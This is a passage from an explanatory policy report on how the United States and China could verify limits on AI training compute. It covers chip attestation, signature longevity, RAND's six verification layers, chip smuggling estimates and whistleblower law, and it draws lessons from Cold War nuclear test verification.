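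Distrust would complicate attestation between the two states however they arranged it. A Chinese official auditing an American data centre would have to accept certificates from Nvidia, which the US government might order to certify a false key. An American official auditing a cluster of Huawei chips would have the same doubt about Huawei. If a Chinese data centre used Nvidia chips, the American official might accept the certificates, but the Chinese operator would wonder what else the chips were reporting and would have every opportunity to tamper with them.

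### Making a device that both sides can trust

One proposed remedy is to publish the design of the security parts so that engineers from both countries can look for weaknesses. Baker and colleagues call for open, heavily tested designs for secure start-up, protected execution and tamper-proofing, which makers of leading AI chips would then have to adopt. Inspectors would also need to scan the finished chip's layout to confirm that it matches the published design, but the method for this is still a research problem, and a scan might miss the subtlest alterations. The rest of the chip would probably stay secret, and a hidden circuit there might bypass the published security parts.

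Random selection makes it harder to slip in altered devices, but as with spot checks on a training log, inspectors will probably miss a single bad item. If one country supplies 1,000 monitoring devices, one of them altered, and the other country takes apart 100 at random, it has a 10 percent chance of finding the altered one. The receiving country can reduce the remaining danger by also assigning the devices to sites at random, so that the supplier cannot direct the altered one to the most sensitive site. But sampling does not help if every device has the same concealed flaw, because the inspectors would have no clean one for comparison.

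Each country can also make its own version of a device, as in Cankaya's auditing environment, so that neither has to trust the other's factory. This suits simple devices much better than AI chips. Making an AI chip jointly would require the United States to share manufacturing technology that it is trying to withhold. The Match Act, another bill in the defence package, would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

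The remaining option is to use devices outside the chip, such as network taps and power sensors. Baker and colleagues note that on-chip attestation, unlike some of these devices, may require owners to replace insecure chips. They also think that on-chip functions could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Given how much the two states distrust each other now, external devices look like the better main check, with attestation as an additional one. A forger would then have to make the chip's signed reports agree with traffic and power readings from equipment that the chip's maker did not build.

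### When a signature method breaks

A training log may matter for decades, but the methods that protect it may not stay secure that long. Signatures and hashes face different threats.

A signature is safe only while nobody can calculate the secret key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could do that quickly for the most widely used signatures. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary machines, but none yet built is large enough to solve this one. A hash has no secret key, so a forger has to search for a different file with the same hash. For a 256-bit hash, the best known quantum method reduces that search from about 2^256 attempts to 2^128, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second. Hash functions can fail for other reasons, however. Researchers have produced pairs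 of files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function, and a dishonest developer could prepare such a pair, commit to one file and later reveal the other.

If a Chinese company signs a training log in 2026 and somebody breaks the signature method in 2036, anyone could then write a different log, date it 2026 and give it a valid signature. The company could disown the real log, and an American agency could not convince a neutral judge that it hadn't forged the document. But if the company had given the log's hash to the agency in 2026 and a third party had kept a dated copy of the hash, the judge could check the log against it without relying on the signature.

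Both sides can also renew old evidence by hashing the whole archive, including the old signatures and certificates, signing the hash with a newer method, and each keeping a copy. They would have to do this before anyone could forge the old signatures, because afterwards nobody could be sure that the archive contained no forgeries.

A chip is harder to update than an archive, because its key and often its signing method are set at the factory. The NSA made this point about hardware in general on 2 December 2026, when it urged the owners and suppliers of American national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attack by quantum computers. In a statement quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the agency warned that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust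 "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", and that buying unprotected equipment could lead to costly replacement. In October it had called the danger "trust now, exploit later", according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*.

Also on 2 December, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint statement about AI. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports the agencies as saying that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies did not name the systems, and they said the threat was neither immediate nor widespread. In a joint statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Apple,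 Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then declared strong support for the government's guidance and for moving "as soon as possible".

Earlier that week, Anthropic had published theoretical papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum cryptography. One paper describes a quantum attack that would beat known attacks only for keys much larger than anyone uses. The company said the results have no practical effect on today's security but lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which the American signature standard ML-DSA relies on.

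Stern's (2026) presentation on the NSA's approved algorithms lists ML-DSA for general use, and LMS and XMSS for signing software and firmware. LMS and XMSS depend on hash functions, so they would remain secure if a discovery about lattices broke ML-DSA. A treaty archive could carry one signature of each kind, so a forger would have to break both. Beijing might still prefer a method its own cryptographers chose, and adding a third signature that used it would cost very little.

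## RAND's six layers and the problem of undeclared training

A training log describes only the chips that the developer has declared, however well the developer signs, preserves and re-executes it. A large hidden run would need only a small share of the world's chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an estimate that leading designers' chips have a combined computing power equal to about 20 million H100s. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example are about 0.15 percent of that total.

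In a RAND paper of July 2025, Baker and colleagues divide undeclared training into two problems. A developer might do secret work in a data centre that the verifier knows about, or use chips that the verifier doesn't know about. They propose six layers of verification, each a set of similar methods that could, if fully developed, check compliance without the others.

| Layer | What it observes | Who must cooperate | Readiness | What could defeat it |
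|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Code, data and weights on the chip | Chip makers and the state being checked | Slowest; insecure chips may need replacing | Flaws or hidden alterations in the chip |
| Off-chip network taps | Data passing between chips | Data-centre operators and, for the strongest version, makers of networking hardware | Needs development; some versions fit existing equipment | Encrypted traffic or untapped links |
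| Off-chip analog sensors | Power use, temperature, electromagnetic signals | Data-centre operators | Simple sensors, but unsolved problems of analysis | Violations smaller than the measurement error |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees choose to report | The state being checked, which must let staff meet the verifier | Ready with little preparation | A small, loyal, closely watched staff |
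| Interviews of personnel | Inconsistencies in employees' answers | The same state, and employers | Ready with little preparation | Staff who can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence activities | Human sources, communications, computer systems | Nobody in the state being checked | Already in use | Good counter-intelligence |

Baker and colleagues describe each layer's readiness in words rather than years, but the layers' requirements suggest how widely they differ. A whistleblower office needs a secure building and some staff. The most precise taps or sensors might require making and installing millions of devices, one for every chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

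### Power meters and missing computation

Sensors are meant to detect secret work at a known site. The verifier uses their readings to estimate how much computation the chips did, subtracts the declared work, and asks about the remainder.

An H100 draws up to about 700 watts. At the example's rate of 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, it performs about 5.7 × 10^11 FLOP for each joule of energy. The 29,000 chips together draw about 20 megawatts and use 1.75 × 10^14 joules in 100 days, so

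1.75 × 10^14 joules × 5.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule ≈ 10^26 FLOP.

If the declared jobs account for only 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the operator has to explain the other fifth.

The weak point in estimating compute from power use is the figure for FLOP per joule, which depends on the number format, the chip's speed and temperature, and how often it fetches data from memory. For a total of 10^26 FLOP, a 10 percent error in that figure amounts to 10^25 FLOP, as much as the leading training runs of 2024 used. The same power reading may also fit several kinds of work, each with a different FLOP total.

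Baker and colleagues suggest two other checks. The verifier can compare the hours that chips were active with the hours an efficient developer would have needed. It can also compare changes in power use with the pattern the declared job should produce. The first check penalises honest developers with inefficient code, because their wasted hours look like hidden work. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier help such developers improve their code, but acknowledge that this would transfer technology, which neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to welcome.

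MIRI, Cankaya's institute, warns in its 2026 *Summary* of its verification research that indirect methods are hard to make robust against an opponent, especially as algorithms improve and training spreads over more sites. Sensors therefore seem better suited to finding a large hidden training run than to enforcing an exact limit, and they cannot find a site where nobody has installed them.

### Counting chips from factory to data centre

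The hardware layers depend mainly on knowing where chips are to find hidden sites. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that chips are useful to count because frontier training needs huge numbers of them, they are easier to detect than data or algorithms, and a government can restrict who gets them. Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, inspectors would follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, checking owners and locations and perhaps using cameras and hard-to-copy identifiers. Chips already in use would need tracing backwards.

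The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows what such a check can reveal. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes these figures from Bloomberg's reporting and treats the missing 50,000 chips as possible smuggling, though it allows that none may have reached China. The missing chips would be more than enough for the example run.

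Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and even the low end is ten times the example cluster. Epoch started from indictments and press reports alleging that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or been diverted. It discounted these for false allegations and failed deliveries, then scaled up the result, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. That fraction is little more than an informed guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A second estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and their sales, was somewhat higher.

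CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch also cites a ChinaTalk analyst's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The rough agreement among the estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch's count of dealers follows the CNAS method, so an error in the original data on dealers would affect all three.

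Trade records offer a partly separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Searches for individual chips find far less. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found at least 56 restricted chips in six months of Chinese universities' purchasing records, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in three years of trade data. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow, because it counted only chips that the documents named.

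These figures are not evidence that China is hiding a training run from the United States, and most smuggled chips may be used for ordinary commercial work. But even owners who obeyed every other rule would have a reason not to declare these chips, because doing so would expose their suppliers to American prosecution. An agreement would probably have to include an amnesty for declared chips, which Congress might see as a reward for smuggling.

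Public estimates are also too rough to serve as a register. In April 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of the world's total AI chips by about one million H100-equivalents, after finding that it had not subtracted Oracle's chips from another category. The error was larger than Epoch AI's central estimate of all AI chips smuggled into China. An official register could use serial numbers, whereas Epoch AI relies mainly on Nvidia's revenue and estimated prices.

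The two governments would start with different records. The US government can question Nvidia about the chips in American data centres, but the Chinese government would have to take Nvidia's sales ledger largely on trust. The positions are reversed for Huawei's chips, and customs data would not help because a chip made and used in China crosses no border. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but that would still be a lot of chips, so American inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories as well as data centres.

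Plan A, a proposed agreement between the two countries, relies heavily on such tracing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, though *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects. At that rate, if the stock is 20 million H100-equivalents, the governments would miss 300,000.

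### People who know

A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, suppliers and guards as well as AI engineers. Published credits suggest how many people work on a frontier model: 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini.

If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^287, or about 94 percent. With 30 people, it would be 26 percent. If the state had picked those 30 so that each had only a 0.1 percent chance of reporting, it would be 3 percent. The size and selection of the team therefore matter far more than the number of hotlines.

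An employee under surveillance cannot safely use a hotline. Baker and colleagues would instead require companies to send relevant staff on regular visits to an office that the verifier has secured. All visits would last the same time, so the company could not identify an informer by the length of the visit. On a supervised computer in the office, employees could read the company's declarations about their own work. The verifier would see only a hash of the declaration, which it could compare with the hash it had already received. An engineer who knew nothing of a secret run might still notice that the declaration gave the wrong dates for a declared run.

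Rewards could encourage whistleblowers to come forward. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. In 2016 the broker Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $415 million for misusing customers' money, and three people who had exposed the misuse later shared $83 million. Large rewards also attract false claims, so Baker and colleagues propose paying only for allegations that someone else could confirm.

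Inspectors could interview engineers who would not come forward on their own. They could ask several of them separately what a cluster was doing in a particular week, then compare their answers with one another and with the job schedule. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further, proposing to station inspectors alongside staff in laboratories and data centres. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list to protect trade secrets. They decline to recommend better lie detectors, which governments could easily abuse.

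Current law in both countries would deter the most useful informers. The American Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but it doesn't protect those who tell a foreign inspector. An engineer who gave the same information to a Chinese official could face prosecution under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which allows up to 15 years in prison for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects some safety staff at frontier developers, but only when they report within the company or to American authorities.

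China also rewards some reports to its own regulators. Since late 2021, its market-supervision authorities have been able to pay up to one million yuan for information about serious violations. But Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who unlawfully gives state secrets or intelligence to foreigners, and the 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law expanded the definition of espionage to cover other documents and data that concern national security. Reporting a hidden military training run to foreigners would almost certainly fall under these laws.

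Each country would therefore have to legalise a narrow kind of report to the other. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing reports to describe a violation in enough detail for it to be investigated, but not to include copies of models, data or code. Even then, an engineer would have to trust that the exemption would hold after the report had embarrassed the government. That would be difficult in either country, and more so in China, where courts offer little protection against the security services. Baker and colleagues also mention asylum as an incentive, but the engineer's own government would probably regard such an offer as recruitment of spies.

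### Satellites, power, customs and money

Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's permission. Wasil and colleagues list several open or semi-open sources that agencies could combine with spying. Satellites can photograph cooling equipment. Infrared cameras can detect heat, and nearly all of the example's 20 megawatts of electricity would leave the building as heat. Grid data might reveal a large, unexplained user of electricity, much as economists have compared China's energy use with its reported growth. Customs records can show a surge of chips into a region whose declared data centres do not need them, and banks can flag large payments to hardware suppliers.

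Delivery times for ordinary equipment may also provide clues. A report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* predicts that longer waits for Chinese generators and transformers will be a sign that China is diverting them to its own use. This is weak evidence by itself, because a worldwide building boom would also cause delays.

Each of these sources has limits. Aluminium works also use power and give off heat, shell companies can obscure payments, and states can put equipment underground. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images and financial audits as supplements rather than full layers. Harack and colleagues think unilateral methods can show in broad terms how another state is investing in chips and power, but cannot reliably show what its computers are doing. So intelligence is more useful for choosing where to inspect than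 for proving a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images this way, and has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies.

When evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues propose a series of steps: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive tests and, in an emergency, a temporary shutdown of the suspect's declared clusters. The accusing state may hesitate even to request clarification, because a precise question about a building could reveal a source inside it. A third country would also struggle to judge evidence it was not allowed to see.

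### Training spread over many sites

A developer could divide the 29,000 chips among 58 sites with 500 chips each. The chips at each site would draw about 0.35 megawatts, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial use. Satellites and grid data would lose most of their value as ways to find the chips.

A developer that splits the run must still obtain at least as many chips, and more people probably know about it. Baker and colleagues therefore expect chip tracking and whistleblowers to remain useful when training is spread over fairly small clusters. The sites must also exchange corrections. If they exchanged a full two-terabyte set at every step, as in the earlier example, each would need a connection of about two terabits a second. Methods that exchange corrections less often need much less bandwidth, so unusual traffic is an uncertain sign of a split run.

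Harack and colleagues assume, to be safe, that training across many data centres will become almost as efficient as training in one, so their verification plans have to cover small sites too. Covering consumer hardware would be far more intrusive. About 100 high-end gaming chips match 33 H100s, so the example run would take roughly 88,000 gaming chips, and no government could easily register every gaming computer. Baker and colleagues accept that a network of gaming computers would undermine the hardware layers and leave only the layers based on people.

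Some of the sites might be in a third country. Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Renting foreign computing power this way is generally legal under American rules, Epoch notes, so estimates of smuggling would not include it. An audit of every site in China and the United States would also miss it. Washington had already asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune, but monitoring shipments does not show who is training on the chips. Malaysia and other host countries would have to join the agreement or accept its inspectors.

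### Layers that fail together

If three layers each miss half of all violations, and their failures are independent, together they miss only 0.5^3, or one in eight. As with repeated audits, most of that gain disappears if they share a weakness. Assume that 40 percent of violations are secret state projects that all three layers always miss, and that each layer misses one in six of the rest. Each still misses half overall:

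0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5.

But together they now miss

0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)^3 ≈ 0.40,

or two violations in five.

The three hardware layers are likely to fail together at a hidden site, because on-chip features, taps and sensors only work once someone has found the chips. Baker and colleagues offer a partial alternative, a chip that stops working unless it receives regular approval. This would make undeclared chips useless, but only after inspectors had found the factories and any older clusters. It would also give somebody a remote off switch, which is what China feared in the H20. Taps and sensors could also fail together if the same trusted computers analyse the data from both.

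Whistleblowers and interviews are just as closely linked, because a small team that the state has vetted, isolated and watched would defeat both, along with much of the work of human spies. Signals intelligence may be the most independent of this group, because intercepting messages and breaking computer security depend less on anyone's disloyalty.

The claim that layers reinforce each other is stronger for layers from different groups, and two of these are probably more useful than three from the same group. A state that keeps chips off the register needs smugglers or a secret production line, as well as builders and technicians for the hidden site. Tampering with a chip's design would require people at the manufacturer, where a change normally needs several approvals. Evading the hardware layers therefore tends to create more witnesses, and a state that tries to limit them has a harder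 time evading those layers.

### How soon

Baker and colleagues expect the personnel layers to give some assurance with little preparation, but think a state could probably get round the hardware layers until research advances substantially. Harack and colleagues, also writing in July 2025, take a similar view of the hardware. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if the rules were adopted immediately, but could after five years of serious effort.

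Some later writers are more optimistic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on the size of training runs, backed by chip tracking. It says this would be technically sufficient if states acted now. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* likewise says that only political will is missing.

Much of the disagreement arises because the writers want to verify different things and would allow different degrees of intrusion. Checking detailed rules on data and models without revealing any secrets requires equipment that nobody has finished. Stopping very large runs at known sites is easier, particularly if foreign inspectors may walk around and question the staff. But enforcing even a simple limit on how many chips a country may own requires knowing whether it has undeclared chips, which is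 the hardest thing to establish. Estimates of smuggling range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so the claim that states could enforce a strict limit today looks too confident.

Delay has mixed effects. According to the United Nations, computing power used for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months, so a fixed stock of hidden chips falls further behind the largest declared runs each year. But better algorithms let the same chips train a more capable model, and Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They also expect AI to take over some of the engineering work, which would leave fewer people to interview or blow the whistle. The layers that are ready first may therefore be weakening by the time the hardware layers are reliable.

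## How the United States and the Soviet Union came to accept each other's instruments

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union also had to decide how a rival could check that they were keeping to a limit on weapons without learning how the weapons worked. They failed to agree on inspections of underground nuclear tests in 1963, but in 1988 each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site.

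### Three inspections or seven

An underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does. Seismometers could show that some tremors were natural, for instance because they began deeper than anyone could drill. But the State Department acknowledged in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* that seismic evidence alone could not prove that a tremor was an explosion. Inspections were supposed to settle the doubtful cases. A team would search the area from the air and on the ground and, if necessary, drill for radioactive debris.

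In August 1960 Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Moscow withdrew the offer in 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in spies. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three again. He believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had proposed two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and no interpreter had been present. President Kennedy pointed out in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that eight to ten was already a large reduction from an earlier demand for 12 to 20. By February 1963 Washington was asking for seven.

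That month William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, told the CIA's director, John McCone, that he expected 40 or 50 unidentified tremors a year in the Soviet Union. McCone's note of the conversation, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), adds that Foster thought American intelligence might explain as many as half of them, and that six inspections would be acceptable. Suppose that inspectors chose tremors at random and always recognised a test when they inspected one. Their chance of catching at least one hidden test would then be:

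| Hidden tests and unexplained tremors | 3 inspections | 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 test among 50 tremors | 6% | 14% |
| 5 tests among 50 tremors | 28% | 55% |
| 5 tests among 25 tremors | 50% | 84% |

In practice inspectors would do better than this, because a tremor in a region without earthquakes would attract attention. Even so, the figures do not show that either three or seven inspections was the right number. Seven would be far too few for anyone who feared a single secret test. Foster's staff thought that only a series of tests would matter, and that the Soviet Union could not hide a series. McCone disagreed, arguing in a paper attached to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) that the Soviet Union could conceal a useful series by planning carefully and scattering the test sites.

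Soviet diplomats said that Washington's willingness to halve its demand proved the original number was baseless. At the disarmament talks in Geneva, Romania's delegate quoted American politicians who admitted that their government had overestimated the number of earthquakes by relying on records from 1932 to 1936. These criticisms were partly fair, but a lower estimate of earthquakes was also a good technical reason to ask for fewer inspections. Seismologists could estimate how many tremors would remain unexplained, but governments had to decide how many of those to leave uninspected. Khrushchev's number was no more scientific. He told Kennedy that inspection was unnecessary and that he had conceded it only to reach an agreement. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks likewise describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept.

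The two sides had not agreed on what an inspection was. On 13 March the American delegate Charles Stelle described how one would work under the American proposal (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Plenary Meeting*, 1963). The Americans and British would choose which tremor to investigate. They would send about 14 of their own experts, with up to 14 more from countries outside the two military alliances, to search an area of up to 500 square kilometres. The Soviet government could exclude a sensitive defence site. The Americans could then inspect the rest of the area or cancel the visit without using up one of the seven inspections, and abuse of the right to exclude sites could be grounds for leaving the treaty.

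Stelle also proposed seven automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory, each with a sealed recorder inside and an identical recorder outside. Soviet staff would collect the outside record, perhaps weekly, and foreign technicians would visit up to eight times a year to collect the sealed one. The Soviet Union could therefore see what data each station was gathering, and the technicians could check whether anyone had altered the weekly reports. Cankaya's network tap gives the data-centre operator a copy of the outgoing hashes for a similar reason.

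On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections altogether, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks. Three weeks later the governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where inspectors were not needed. Underground tests continued, and that August American officials began preparing larger ones.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

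The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, the energy released by about 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Both governments said they would respect the limit, but a dispute over verification delayed ratification. The United States estimated the yields of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) cites an official estimate that these figures were within a factor of two of the true yield 95 percent of the time. A 150-kiloton test might therefore look like anything from 75 to 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test had about one chance in 40 of appearing legal, and the chance that two such tests would both appear legal was about one in 1,600. That calculation assumes independent errors, but a mistake about the rock at the test site would distort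 both estimates in the same direction.

The Reagan administration wanted to measure the size of nuclear explosions with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and send electrical pulses down it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes more and more of the cable, so each pulse returns sooner than the last. The timing of the pulses shows how fast the shock wave is moving through the rock, and a larger explosion produces a faster wave.

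Moscow preferred seismic measurement. American officials expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at the main Soviet site, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 for the best seismic methods used from abroad. But Lamb reports that seismic methods could probably match CORRTEX once calibrated for the site, and a few direct measurements there could help with the calibration. The American case for using CORRTEX routinely was therefore weaker than these figures suggest.

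In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to try both methods in a Joint Verification Experiment. Twenty specialists from each country visited the other's test site the following month. The final agreement ran to 105 pages. On 17 August 1988 the Americans exploded one of their own bombs in Nevada, and on 14 September the Soviets exploded one of theirs at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Both sides could measure each explosion with cables at the test site and with readings from five distant seismic stations in each country. Each side also gave the other seismic data and yields for five of its earlier tests.

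Moscow had suggested that each side bring its own bomb to the other's site. The visitors would then have known the approximate yield from the design and could have judged both methods against it. In the actual experiment, each host used its own bomb, so the visitors had no such figure. The two sides agreed instead to treat the yield measured by a cable in the bomb's own shaft as the true yield. The experiment could show whether a cable in a separate hole agreed with that measurement, but an error common to all the cable measurements could have gone unnoticed.

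Each host worried about what its visitors might learn besides the yield. Lamb identifies three main risks:

- Foreign staff would spend about ten weeks at the site and could watch the preparations.
- They would need to examine the outside of the canister that held the bomb, because its shape could distort the measurement. For some advanced weapons, the shape might give away part of the design.
- The cables could pick up the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion, which contains detailed information about how the bomb works.

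American engineers designed the CORRTEX recorders not to capture the sensitive part of the pulse, and Lamb notes that the United States could insist on the same for Soviet equipment. Metal enclosures could block stray signals. A list of the project's files at the National Archives includes an evaluation of an "anti-intrusion device" and a memo on "intrusiveness issues".

On the day of the second test, the White House declared that the experiment had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). Even before the experiment, it had wanted Moscow to accept the method, so its statement is weak evidence of how well the method worked. The diplomatic result was clearer, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the two tests with making it possible to ratify the 1974 treaty. In June 1990 the governments signed new verification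 protocols for that treaty and for a 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. The protocols allowed on-site measurement of weapon tests with planned yields above 50 kilotons, and both treaties entered into force that December. The Soviet Union had already carried out its last nuclear test by then, so the Americans never used the new rules at a Soviet weapon test.

CORRTEX could not have resolved the dispute of 1963, because it works only within metres of an explosion that the host has announced in advance. It cannot find a secret test, just as a network tap cannot find a secret data centre.

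### Two demands on a shared instrument

An inspector who uses an instrument on another state's secrets needs assurance that its reading is true, which specialists call authentication. The host needs assurance that the instrument reveals nothing beyond the agreed result, which they call certification.

It is easy to build a measuring device that satisfies only one side. The host cannot rule out a hidden recorder in a sealed box the inspector brings, and the inspector cannot rule out that a box supplied by the host contains a circuit that always gives the answer the host wants. The two sides can design the device together and take sample copies apart, but whoever handles it last could still have changed it. The inspector would like to keep the device after the measurement to check for tampering, but the host would want to prevent that if the device might have stored something secret.

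Verifying yields with CORRTEX was fairly easy because the governments had agreed to disclose them, and the position of the shock wave revealed little else. Warheads are harder to inspect because the radiation measurements that could confirm a warhead's contents are secret.

The usual solution is an information barrier, a sealed system that takes the secret measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and displays only whether the object passed. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed one under the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002. Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian minister who helped launch the initiative, had led the Soviet technical team in Nevada (James Martin Center; Nicholas, 2023, *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative*). The agency was to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons while its form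 was still secret. The agency's inspectors come from many countries, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states from helping others build weapons, so an accidental disclosure could also have broken the treaty.

According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, the system would test whether a closed container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade (which VCDNP defines as at least 93 percent plutonium-239), and whether there was enough of it. Each form of plutonium gives off gamma rays with characteristic energies, so a gamma-ray detector can measure the proportion of each form. A second detector counts neutrons that arrive close together, which come from atoms splitting. The computer combines this count with the proportions to estimate the mass. The inspectors would see only whether the container passed or failed each test, not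 the readings.

The thresholds have to be fixed in advance, because inspectors who can choose a new threshold after each yes-or-no answer can work out the secret value. If they knew that a container held less than 8 kilograms, ten answers would give them the mass to within 8 grams. An AI inspector could find the size of a training run the same way, by repeatedly changing the FLOP limit in a "compliant or not" test.

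The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 without a verification agreement in force. Shea (2001) had noted in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that it placed no legal commitment on the parties. Technical work continued, and scientists demonstrated a prototype measuring device in 2009, but the demonstration did not settle whether inspectors could trust such a device. Inspectors could test it on ordinary plutonium samples, but they could not open a secret container to check the device's result. A tampered device might pass every test and give a false result only when it measured the real object.

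Inspectors also cannot use the three questions to tell a warhead part from another piece of plutonium with the same properties. Persbo and Bjorningstad argue that nobody can be certain about a warhead without opening it and exposing its design, so governments have to accept some uncertainty. They add that inspectors are unlikely to be able to confirm that a state has declared all its warheads.

### What carries over to training logs

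AI negotiators can borrow some useful methods from nuclear verification. They can agree on a narrow question, remove secret data before anything leaves the site, and test the equipment together before a treaty depends on it. The auditing environment in Cankaya's design is a kind of information barrier.

Ideas are now moving in the other direction too. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport", a chain of cryptographic commitments that would follow each warhead through its life. The other country could demand selected entries, and zero-knowledge proofs would show that the records met the treaty's terms. As in a training log, a false entry would still match its own hash, so inspectors would need physical measurements to compare with the passport.

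Such measurements are harder in AI because models and auditing programs are software. Plutonium gives off the same gamma rays in Russia as in the United States and cannot be copied, but a developer could copy a model, show one copy to inspectors and continue training another elsewhere. At 10 gigabytes a second, copying the two-terabyte checkpoint from the earlier example takes less than four minutes. Both sides would also have to repeat their checks every time the auditing programs were updated.

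War on the Rocks warns that the host must also consider what future AI systems might infer from stored compliance data. A series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. Keeping records allows later audits, which Cankaya wants, but it also gives the rival more time to analyse any records it holds.

AI data centres also differ from nuclear test sites in who owns them. In 1988 each government controlled its test site and the weapon it exploded there, so it could decide what the visitors saw. Private companies own most of the leading American AI data centres, and they would have trade secrets and customers' data to protect as well as state secrets. The US government would need legal power to admit Chinese inspectors, and companies would want to know who would compensate them for a leak. The timing differs too, since a nuclear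 test was announced and took weeks to prepare, while a data centre runs all day and may switch between commercial and military work.

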